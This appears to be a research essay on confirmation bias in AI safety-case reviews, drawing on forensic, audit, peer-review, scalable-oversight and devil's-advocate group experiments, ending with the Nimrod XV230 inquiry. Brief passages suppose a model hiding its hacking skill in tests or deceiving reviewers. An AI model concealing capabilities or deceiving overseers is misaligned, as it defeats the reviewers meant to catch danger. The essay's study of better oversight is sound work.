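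Later work found similar effects elsewhere. DNA analysts judged the same mixed sample differently when they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), handwriting experts who knew of a confession were more likely to attribute a signature to the suspect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a systematic review by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko, who counted 29 studies showing an influence of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

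Not every experiment finds this bias. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) gave fingerprint examiners and students different amounts of case information before they compared prints. Hiding the information, or removing the irrelevant parts, made no difference. The examiners were better than the students at comparing fingerprints but no better at comparing footwear marks, a related task. An expert in cybersecurity may likewise have no special ability to judge whether a model is concealing its intentions.

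Open University's *CSI*, an article by psychologists who reviewed studies of contextual bias, criticises the studies for using small samples and not measuring accuracy. If nobody knows whether two prints really match, an examiner who changes their judgement might be correcting a mistake. So the experiments show that experts can be influenced, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how much expertise protects them.

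*Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017) surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries. Most believed that they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower. Many recognised bias in other examiners but not in themselves, and fewer than half supported blind testing. If AI safety reviewers are similar, their own opinions would be a poor guide to whether they need someone to search for disconfirming evidence.

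### Auditors, software testers and peer reviewers

Financial auditors provide the most encouraging results. In 1984 Thomas Kida asked experienced auditors to assess whether a company would fail or, in another version, whether it would survive. The wording had little effect, though it should have changed the answers a lot if the auditors had simply looked for evidence of whatever the question suggested. Both groups concentrated on signs of failure. James Smith and Kida reviewed the wider research in 1991 and found that biases common among students were often smaller or absent when auditors did familiar work.

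One possible explanation is that auditors have more to fear from approving a failing company than from doubting a healthy one. If so, the finding is relevant to AI reviewers' incentives as much as to their expertise. Safety reviewers who expect blame for a delay but not for a missed danger would have the opposite incentive.

Software testers seem to behave more like Wason's students. Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and colleagues reported in 1994 that testers favoured inputs the program was supposed to handle over inputs that might break it. Greater expertise and a more complete specification reduced this tendency but did not remove it. In 2019 Iflaah Salman, Burak Turhan and Sira Vegas asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a written specification. The students wrote significantly more tests that conformed to the specification than tests that departed from it. Time pressure did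 not significantly worsen the imbalance, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough to correct it.

Scientific peer review is even closer to reviewing a safety case, because peer reviewers also read a finished argument and look for faults. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical methods but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views.

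Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in 2010, with reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. The 210 reviewers who responded had each received one of two versions of an invented clinical trial, one in which the treatment made a difference and one in which it did not. Of those who received the positive version, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who received the other. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors that the researchers had planted in the positive version, compared with 0.85 in the other. They also gave the positive version a higher score for its methods, although both versions had the same methods.

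This preference for positive findings differs slightly from confirmation bias, because the reviewers need not have believed in the treatment beforehand. But the result is worrying for safety cases, because experts who liked a conclusion found only half as many errors in the document supporting it. As far as they knew, they were doing a real review for a journal.

### Checking an AI model that is usually right

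*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than the people checking them. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. A safety reviewer whose company has released many models without disaster may start with a similar expectation. But the participants were not experts, and they checked answers to questions rather than safety arguments.

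In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave their best guess and then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read an answer from the somewhat newer GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4.

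| | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| People before consulting the model | 55% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| People after consulting the model | 69% |
| People who also saw arguments for both answers | 73% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Model alone | 75% |
| People with the model's answer and online research | 74% |
| People who also had the model's list of questions | 73% |
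| Ten people with online research but no AI | 73% |

Neither protocol significantly improved overall accuracy. In the first experiment, however, people who saw arguments for both answers were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Reading both sides made them less inclined to follow the model in general. Since the model was right three times out of four, most of that extra caution was unnecessary, and the benefit hardly affected the average. A company deciding whether to release a model should care less about the average than Recchia and colleagues had reason to. If the company's model is safe, a challenger adds little except delay. The challenger's purpose is to help when the company is wrong, and the arguments in the experiment helped people when the model was wrong.

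This result needs some caution because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the second experiment's list of questions produced no such benefit. People who saw both arguments were also worse at judging how likely they were to be right. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning had no significant effect.

Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the person caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The researchers warn that catching contradictions would probably not work against a model that was good at deception.

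In the second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answer after researching the question online, even when the answer was wrong. So did a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The 2026 version of the paper, by Recchia and colleagues, quotes some of their written explanations, which suggest why. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right.

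A safety reviewer could easily mistake a failure to find flaws for good evidence that there are none. It is good evidence only if the search would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Twenty minutes of reading about an unfamiliar area of law, or two days of reading about an unfamiliar model, may not be enough for that.

Confidence may also have risen because the model made its mistakes on questions where the easiest evidence to find was misleading, so even an unbiased person would have become more confident in the wrong answer. The ten people who worked without AI are too few to settle this. Their average score was about the same as everyone else's, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored lower than almost all of that group. Perhaps seeing the model's answers moved people's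 accuracy closer to the model's, raising the lowest scores and reducing the highest.

The list of questions failed, and experts judged that only 39% of its questions would have helped someone discover the model's mistakes. Several participants worked through the list, found nothing wrong, and took this as confirmation. A challenger who works from a list of concerns written by the safety team, or by the model itself, could do the same.

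Recchia and colleagues also reconsidered a more optimistic 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. People may have relied on their own knowledge when they already knew the answer and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy works only while reviewers know things the model does not, and it will become less useful because modern models know far more than the ones in these experiments.

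### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with two sets of instructions meant to correct the bias. Some students were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

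Simply telling people to be fair did little. Asking them to consider the opposite worked much better, and it also worked in a second experiment, in which students chose questions to test whether someone was an extravert or an introvert. The researchers thought that people wanted to be fair but failed to think of the other possibility.

This technique takes little effort to use in a safety review. If a test produces a reassuring result, the reviewer asks what objections would have come up if it had failed, and checks whether they apply anyway. This works well against double standards in reading evidence, but it is less likely to help someone notice an attack that nobody has tried, since there is no result to reverse.

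Training can help too. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge published a study of 290 graduate students who played a game that teaches people to recognise biases. Because of the course timetable, some played it before and some after they worked on a business case about whether a motor-racing team should race or withdraw. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected. Those who played the game first were 29% less likely to choose the biased solution, which was to race. The study is unusually relevant because the students had to decide whether to go ahead with something risky. But they did the case as coursework, and they had not spent years building the car.

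If these results carry over, a company should train all its reviewers, whether or not it appoints a challenger. The results also slightly weaken the argument for a separate role, since anyone who asks the right questions can get some of the benefit. But a challenger has no other job, and so is less likely than a busy reviewer to forget to ask them.

### Hiding irrelevant context

Forensic laboratories have instead tried keeping biasing information away from the examiner. Some tell fingerprint examiners nothing about an investigation beyond what is in the prints. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes a less strict method called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the crime scene evidence before receiving potentially biasing information. The FBI changed its own procedures after it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon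 lawyer.

This requires a way to decide what is irrelevant. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, uses a definition based on the same probabilities as the likelihood ratio. Let c be the claim, e the evidence and x a piece of context. The context is relevant if at least one of these is true:

P(e|c, x) ≠ P(e|c)

P(e|not c, x) ≠ P(e|not c)

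An examiner should know that a fingerprint came from a curved surface, because the curve affects how the print looks. A confession may be excellent evidence of guilt, but it is irrelevant to the examiner's task because it does not affect how the print looks.

The same distinction applies to safety tests. Someone grading a model's answers about chemical weapons needs to know whether the filter was switched off, because that changes what a safe or unsafe system would produce. The grader does not need to know that the launch is next Tuesday, that the previous model was harmless, or that a colleague has already marked the answer as acceptable.

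*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) discusses the common objection that context makes decisions more accurate. That may be true for a person who has to weigh all the evidence, but problems arise when several people use the same context. The Open University psychologists give the example of an analyst who interprets DNA evidence with the help of a confession. A jury that hears about both may think that they support each other independently, when the confession has in effect been counted twice. In an AI company, a grader might give the new model the benefit of the doubt because the last one was harmless. If the executives also take comfort from the last model's record, they count that record twice.

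Thompson's calculations suggest that if irrelevant context leads examiners to declare a match on slightly weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. But this comes from a mathematical model, and the experiment by Pena and colleagues found no benefit from hiding the context. Hiding context is a well-reasoned method, but direct evidence that it improves decisions is still limited.

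Blinding is only partly possible in AI companies. Graders can work without knowing which model wrote an answer, but a reviewer of the whole safety case knows what the company wants. At that stage, the company can at most control the order in which the reviewer sees the material. The reviewer could read the test results and write down an assessment before reading the author's conclusion.

### How reviewers at AI companies differ from the people in these experiments

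No published controlled experiment appears to have studied people who review safety arguments inside an AI company. Recchia and colleagues note that there is little empirical work on cognitive bias even in scalable oversight generally. Any estimate of the bias in safety reviewers therefore depends on how they differ from the people who have been studied, such as students, freelancers and fingerprint examiners.

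AI safety reviewers have more expertise, at least in AI, than most of the people in these experiments. This should reduce the bias on familiar technical questions, such as whether a test ran correctly. It should help less in judging whether a new model is safe overall, because reviewers seldom learn which of their past approvals were mistakes, whereas auditors find out when a company whose accounts they approved goes bankrupt.

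The stakes are far higher in an AI safety review than in the experiments. The possibility of a catastrophe gives reviewers a strong reason to be accurate, but careers, shares and years of work give some of them a strong reason to want approval. A $15 bonus for accuracy did not eliminate the freelancers' bias. Higher stakes probably increase the bias in people who have already argued for the release, but they may well reduce it in reviewers with no earlier part in the project.

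Sharing an employer with the developers probably makes reviewers more biased. These reviewers know what their audience wants to hear, are told the launch date even when it is irrelevant, and have often followed the project for months. The orthopaedic reviewers had no such connection to the trial they read, and they still missed more errors when they liked the result.

The evidence in a safety case is also more ambiguous than most of the material in these experiments, and context has some of its strongest effects on forensic judgements when the evidence is ambiguous. When a model behaves strangely in a test, a reviewer may have to decide whether it was confused or trying to deceive someone, with no agreed method for telling the difference. This ambiguity probably increases the bias, though a company can limit the effect by writing down what would count as a failure before it runs the test.

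## Experiments on groups: does an assigned devil's advocate help?

Safety cases are usually reviewed and discussed by several people, so a named challenger would have to influence a group. Since the 1970s, researchers have run experiments on groups in which one member is assigned to be a devil's advocate, arguing against the favoured option whatever they believe. Groups with a devil's advocate have generally done better than groups with no criticism, but groups with a member who really disagrees have done better still.

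### Consensus, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

The older experiments mostly compare three ways of reaching a decision. In a consensus group, members talk until they agree. With devil's advocacy, someone attacks the group's plan, and the group revises or defends it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also have to propose an alternative plan based on different assumptions, and the group debates the two. If the plan were to release a chatbot to the public, a devil's advocate would look for flaws in the safety case. In a dialectical inquiry, a second team might argue for releasing it to a thousand vetted customers first.

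Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published the best-known comparison in 1986. They had groups of MBA students work on a business case and rated the quality of their recommendations and of the assumptions behind them. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did better than consensus groups on both measures, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

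In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, a follow-up with more realistic participants, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers over repeated sessions. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus. Members of those groups said they re-examined their own assumptions more, but they accepted the decisions less readily. With practice, the managers made better decisions in less time and reacted better to the procedures, so some of the resistance may come from unfamiliarity.

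One reason for the difference may be that consensus groups don't fully use what their members know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used structured conflict did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. If safety reviewers are similar, a meeting that seeks consensus may add little to the notes they wrote beforehand.

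In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In many of these experiments, the comparison group received one expert's recommendation with no criticism of it, so a company that already has an internal review team should expect a smaller gain. De Dreu and Weingart also warn that the benefits of disagreement break down as conflict becomes more intense.

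The evidence on which form of criticism works best is less consistent. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counted 52 studies since 1969. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies of working managers supported dialectical inquiry. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business simulation game and found that dialectical inquiry left groups in a better long-term position and, contrary to earlier experiments, satisfied them more than either alternative. A company probably gains more from organising some criticism than from choosing the best format for it.

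More recent experiments often use a hidden profile, a problem in which each member has a different part of the information and the group can find the best option only by pooling it. A safety review can be similar if the cybersecurity expert knows about one gap and the account-monitoring team knows about another. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave groups a mystery of this kind. According to Roberto (2012), they asked one member of some groups to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently. These groups made better decisions than groups that discussed the mystery freely, but they had more personal friction. The researchers did not observe what the devil's advocates did, so it is hard to know which part of the instruction helped.

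### What groups choose to read

A group can write a better plan without looking for any new evidence, so these results are only partly relevant to a rule about searching. A team of German psychologists measured the search itself. In their experiments, a group makes a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries a company should invest in. The group then receives a list of further reports, each with a one-sentence summary showing which side it supports, and the members choose together which ones to read. The group's bias is the number of reports it requests that support its preliminary decision minus the number that oppose it.

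Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues published three such experiments in 2000. A group's requests were more one-sided when more of its members had favoured the same option before the discussion, and this held for managers as well. The third experiment used members' individual requests to predict how biased their group would be. Groups that agreed from the start were more biased than predicted, and groups with mixed opinions were less biased. Three reviewers who each lean slightly towards reassuring evidence may therefore lean further once they discuss what to look at.

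Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether a devil's advocate could correct confirmation bias in groups. This experiment is the closest to the proposed rule because it measured the search for contrary evidence and compared assigned dissent with real dissent. The 201 participants, employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, worked in groups of three.

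Each person first chose an option alone. The researchers then used these choices to form two types of group. In some, all three members favoured the same option. In others, two members favoured one option and the third favoured another. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy, which gave four combinations:

| | No devil's advocate | Devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| **All three members agree** | No dissent | Assigned dissent only |
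| **Two members against one** | Real dissent only | Real and assigned dissent |

A release review in which everyone expects approval is in the top-left cell of this table. Appointing a challenger who also expects approval would move it to the top right, while adding a reviewer with real doubts would move it to the bottom row.

Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) summarise their research on groups of two to seven people in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*. They conclude that assigning a devil's advocate reduces one-sided search, but less than real disagreement does.

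In the experiment from 2000, mixed groups were less biased than their members' separate requests would predict. This suggests that the groups' balance did not come merely from each side asking for reports that supported its view. Disagreement seems to have changed what people wanted to read.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey identified confidence as an important part of the explanation. When group members find that everyone agrees, they become more confident that they are right and have little reason to read the other side. A real opponent lowers that confidence. If this is correct, a challenger helps with the search only to the extent that colleagues start to think they could be wrong. A company could check this by having reviewers privately record their confidence before and after they hear the challenge. If their confidence never changes, the challenge may have become a formality.

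This group result differs from Hart and colleagues' finding that confident individuals searched more fairly. Both can be true, because their meta-analysis covered people choosing alone, while confidence in a group comes partly from hearing others agree. But the group result is a reason to doubt that a calm, confident review team will look at both sides without help.

A later set of experiments shows that a sensible instruction can fail when people are confident. Individuals who expect to debate tend to read the other side's arguments first. In *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups do the same. They put people who already agreed into groups of three, with 44 groups of trainee sergeants from a naval college and 41 groups of school students. The sergeants considered whether Germany should replace conscription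 with a professional army, and the students considered whether to shorten secondary school by a year. Half the groups expected to write an essay justifying their decision. The others expected a written debate in which they would have to refute counterarguments. Each group could request any of ten articles, five on each side.

| Average number of articles | Trainee sergeants | School students |
|---|---|---|
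| Supporting articles requested | 2.34 | 2.20 |
| Opposing articles requested | 0.86 | 1.54 |
| Bias when expecting to justify the decision | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Bias when expecting to refute counterarguments | 1.70 | −0.20 |

Unlike the students, the sergeants did not adapt to the task. Kerschreiter and colleagues suspected this was because the sergeants were surer of their opinion, and a further experiment supported that explanation. When moderately confident groups expected to refute counterarguments, they searched in a balanced way or even preferred opposing articles. Highly confident groups preferred supporting articles whatever task they expected.

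Instead of appointing a separate challenger, a company might tell its safety team to prepare for hard questions from the board. On this evidence, that could work if the team already has some doubts but fail if it has none, and teams without doubts most need the help.

Frey and Schulz-Hardt report that the bias was also stronger in groups with a directive leader. Having to justify the decision strengthened it too, but only if the decision might later prove objectively wrong. A release decision has to be justified and might prove wrong, and the group may also have a directive leader if a chief executive has already announced the launch. The challenger should probably not report to the person pushing hardest for release.

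Real and assigned dissent can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. They used the same four combinations of real and assigned dissent, and this tendency fell in groups that had both. A company that finds a reviewer with real doubts may therefore still gain from reserving part of the meeting for criticism.

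### Whether the dissenter has to mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has done the best-known work on why assigned dissent might be weaker than authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. Nemeth and colleagues published two experiments comparing them in 2001. Nemeth describes the experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

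In the first experiment, groups of four sat around a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing from eight ranges, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. The researchers knew from earlier tests that everyone would choose a low figure. Each participant saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them all in advance. In one condition, all three agreed with the participant. In another, one of them argued for high compensation. In a third, that person made exactly the same arguments after the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

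Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter considered both sides and had more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. The role-play seems to have led the devil's advocate group to go over the reasons for their existing view.

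The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if the group knew their real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted objections in every version. The accomplice played either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

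Only authentic dissent led to more solutions, and the solutions were also more creative. The three devil's advocates did not differ from one another on any measure. The result for the third is surprising because this person believed the objections and everyone knew it, yet being asked to play the role was apparently enough to remove the benefit.

Nemeth suggests several reasons. Listeners know that a devil's advocate is acting, even when the advocate believes the argument. They also have less reason to engage, because they cannot change the advocate's mind. An authentic dissenter takes a social risk by persisting, which may persuade others that the objection deserves thought.

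An objection can help a group even when it is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile problem about choosing the best job candidate. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members preferred different candidates did better, even when all of those candidates were wrong. Someone who raises a mistaken concern about a safety case might still get colleagues to look closely enough to find a real flaw.

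Nemeth's experiments are a serious warning for the proposal, but their scope is narrow. Keeping the arguments identical in the scripts was the right way to isolate sincerity, but it meant that nobody could search for new evidence, which is the main thing a named challenger would have time to do. A challenger who finds that the chatbot's filter fails in Portuguese can show colleagues the transcript, which is equally strong evidence whether or not the challenger wanted to stop the release. The researchers also counted thoughts and solutions, and didn't measure whether anyone reached a correct decision or noticed a fault.

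Sincerity probably matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and the challenger has to persuade people to take a possibility seriously. It should also affect how hard the challenger searches, which an experiment cannot measure if the challenger follows a script.

Before choosing a challenger, a company could privately ask staff how likely they think the model is to be unsafe, and why. Someone with real doubts would be the obvious candidate. The company could then ask for that person's own assessment instead of telling them to argue against release, because the second experiment suggests that the label "devil's advocate" could weaken even a sincere objection.

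Asking for an honest assessment also makes objections more informative. A devil's advocate has to object to every model, safe or unsafe, so executives can learn only from the specific evidence that comes with the objection. If the challenger is free to say "I looked hard and found nothing serious", executives can also learn from whether the challenger objects at all. The company would still need to check how hard the person looked.

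If nobody at the company has doubts, it could bring in an outsider who does. Otherwise it would have to assign a challenger and rely on the quality of that person's search. None of the experiments tested telling someone to search for disconfirming evidence and then report honestly, so it is uncertain whether this approach keeps the benefits of authentic dissent.

### Premortems and competing hypotheses

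Some methods avoid putting one person in the awkward position of objecting. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised one of them, the premortem, in which the group imagines that its project has failed, and each member writes down a reason for the failure and then shares it. Since everyone has to name a problem, nobody looks disloyal for doing so.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published the study behind much of the enthusiasm in 1989. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Writers on management often claim that imagining the event this way improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons by 30%. However, the study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, and did not show that the reasons were correct.

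Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. Participants assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic using a premortem or another method, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. This is promising because confidence plays a role in one-sided search, but lower confidence is useful only if the plan has flaws that justify it. If a premortem made reviewers equally nervous about every model, it would cause delays without helping them identify the dangerous ones.

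For a safety review, the premortem may be most useful as a first step. The written answers would show which failures the staff already worry about and who worries most. This would help a company choose a challenger and the first tests to run. The premortem is less likely to uncover a failure that nobody on the team has thought of.

Richards Heuer developed a more elaborate method at the CIA, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts list every plausible explanation, then mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one. They ignore evidence that fits every explanation equally well, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

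Suppose a model fails twelve hacking exercises. It may lack the skill or be hiding it, or the exercises may be too difficult to reveal a weaker skill that is still dangerous. The failures fit all three explanations, so they do little to show which is right. If the model also fails much easier exercises, excessive difficulty becomes a less likely explanation, but the model may still be hiding the skill. A safety team that only asked whether its evidence supported the claim "the model lacks the skill" could miss that the same evidence also fits other explanations.

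Trials of the method as a remedy for confirmation bias have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced the bias only in people without professional experience of analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their final judgements. By contrast, statistically correcting probabilities that did not add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the error by 61%.

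In a 2019 study of 50 intelligence analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method meant to reduce confirmation bias. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps, the evidence that it reduced the bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. A named challenger who fills in a form about alternative explanations will therefore not necessarily judge well. Averaging independent estimates from several reviewers may take less effort and be more accurate, at least when the question has a numerical answer.

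Gregorio Convertino and colleagues tried a computer-based version with groups of three in 2008. Even with this structured method, groups whose members began with different opinions showed less bias than groups whose members agreed.

### Language models as dissenters

An AI company could also ask a language model to raise objections, which would cost little and put no employee's career at risk. De Jong and colleagues doubted that AI could be a convincing challenger in a live discussion, and recent experiments give their doubts some support.

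The most encouraging result comes from a hidden-profile experiment. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated on ten attributes, and the best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings. All members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member privately saw the ratings for two more. Members discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes and then voted. A group succeeded only if all three voted for the best candidate.

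A third of the groups worked without AI. In another third, OpenAI's GPT-5 sent private messages to each member, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. The model was not told which candidate was best. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate by giving reasons to prefer a rival candidate. The devil's advocate role was meant for groups that agreed quickly without considering alternatives. Whenever someone posted a message, the model scored how helpful each intervention would be and made the highest-scoring one if its score exceeded 70 out of 100.

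Without AI, 15 of 46 groups succeeded (32.6%), compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the AI conditions. This large improvement is hard to credit to the devil's advocate, because the intervention had other parts, including a summary that nearly all participants received. The devil's advocate reached 56% of participants when messages were private and 76% when they went to the group, yet the two conditions had the same success rate. This hints that it was not the main cause, although the conditions differed in other ways. A good summary may give a group most of what it needs for a task that involves counting ratings.

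The measure of success also favors groups that agree. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, whatever the answer, and posted about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a third member to join two who already had the right answer. In a safety review, more unanimity would help only if the group were right, and sometimes a lone objector is right instead.

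Each participant's information also pointed to a different candidate, so every group had grounds for real disagreement from the start. Córdova and colleagues suggest testing groups whose members all lean towards the same wrong answer. Such a group would be more like a team that expects to approve a model.

Two other experiments examined groups with unequal power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 48 people in South Korea worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior expected the seniors to decide whether to award part of the junior's pay. The researchers gave the two roles different background information so that seniors would prefer a safe choice and juniors a bolder one. In one of two discussions, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

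With the AI, people were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision, and the juniors' rating of the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96 out of 7. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, did not change significantly. These are ratings of how people felt, and the tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the groups made better decisions.

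The larger study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), tested a second use of AI. It put 96 people into 24 groups, and each group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In some groups, the model posted its own counterarguments, as before. In others, the junior member could also send it objections in private, which it rephrased and posted as its own so that the seniors would not know where they came from.

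| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also passes on junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI passed on juniors' objections anonymously to protect them, but the juniors felt less safe and more marginalised. Interviews suggest this was because seniors gave less weight to what the AI wrote ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and juniors then watched the group dismiss their ideas. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

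The 2026 study of AI counterarguments probably includes the twelve groups from the 2025 study, because the juniors' ratings with AI counterarguments match to two decimal places where the two papers can be compared. It should therefore not count as an independent replication of the favourable result.

A named challenger might collect worries from junior staff who are afraid to raise them. The 2026 result is a reason to do this carefully. Part of the problem there was that the speaker was a machine, and people might listen more to a respected colleague. But the person with the worry may still want to know that the challenger understood it and argued for it properly. The challenger could agree on the wording with that person first and later tell them how the reviewers responded.

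Language models seem more useful for generating objections than for delivering them. A challenger could have a model propose fifty ways the safety case might fail, then pick the most plausible and test those. However, the model might share weaknesses with the one under review, especially if the same company built both.

### From laboratory groups to a safety review

Most hidden-profile experiments have a known correct answer, so researchers can score the groups, and the members together have all the information they need. In a safety review, the decisive fact may be the result of a test that nobody has run. Getting quiet colleagues to speak would not reveal that result, but a challenger with a budget for new tests might. The experiments could therefore understate what a good challenger can achieve, because an assigned devil's advocate with twenty minutes and a fixed set of facts can do little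 except argue.

Discussing more information does not ensure a better decision either. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, found that groups brought out more information when members acted as advocates for the options, but did not make significantly better decisions as they gained experience. A review team could hear every objection and still give each too little weight.

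Most experimental groups were made up of strangers, which could affect the results in either direction. *Group composition and decision making* compared how well groups of strangers and groups of people who knew each other solved a murder mystery. Strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when the clues were divided among the members. Colleagues may find it easier to tell each other what they know, but they also have more to lose from a quarrel because they will need each other's help on the next project. Few experiments reproduce that risk, or the presence of a boss who wants a particular answer. Fjermestad notes that leadership is missing from the experimental studies.

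Most groups also met only once, whereas the same people at a company might review several models a year. The managers in the 1989 experiment improved with practice, which suggests that a review team could learn to use criticism well. But those managers were solving a new problem each time. If a challenger objects to five releases in a row and none causes visible harm, colleagues may no longer take the sixth objection seriously, even if the sixth model is dangerous.

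## What other high-stakes fields show about assigned challengers

Nuclear operators, space agencies, auditors and intelligence services have long assigned people to challenge decisions that could end badly. Their records show how the role works under deadlines, budgets and office politics, which experiments on devil's advocates mostly leave out. In one well-documented example, several people were responsible for checking a safety case and none of them did it properly.

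### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an inquiry into the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling and reached a hot air duct, in a bay with no fire suppression system. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

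The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the aircraft should have found hazards like this one. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, did most of the work.

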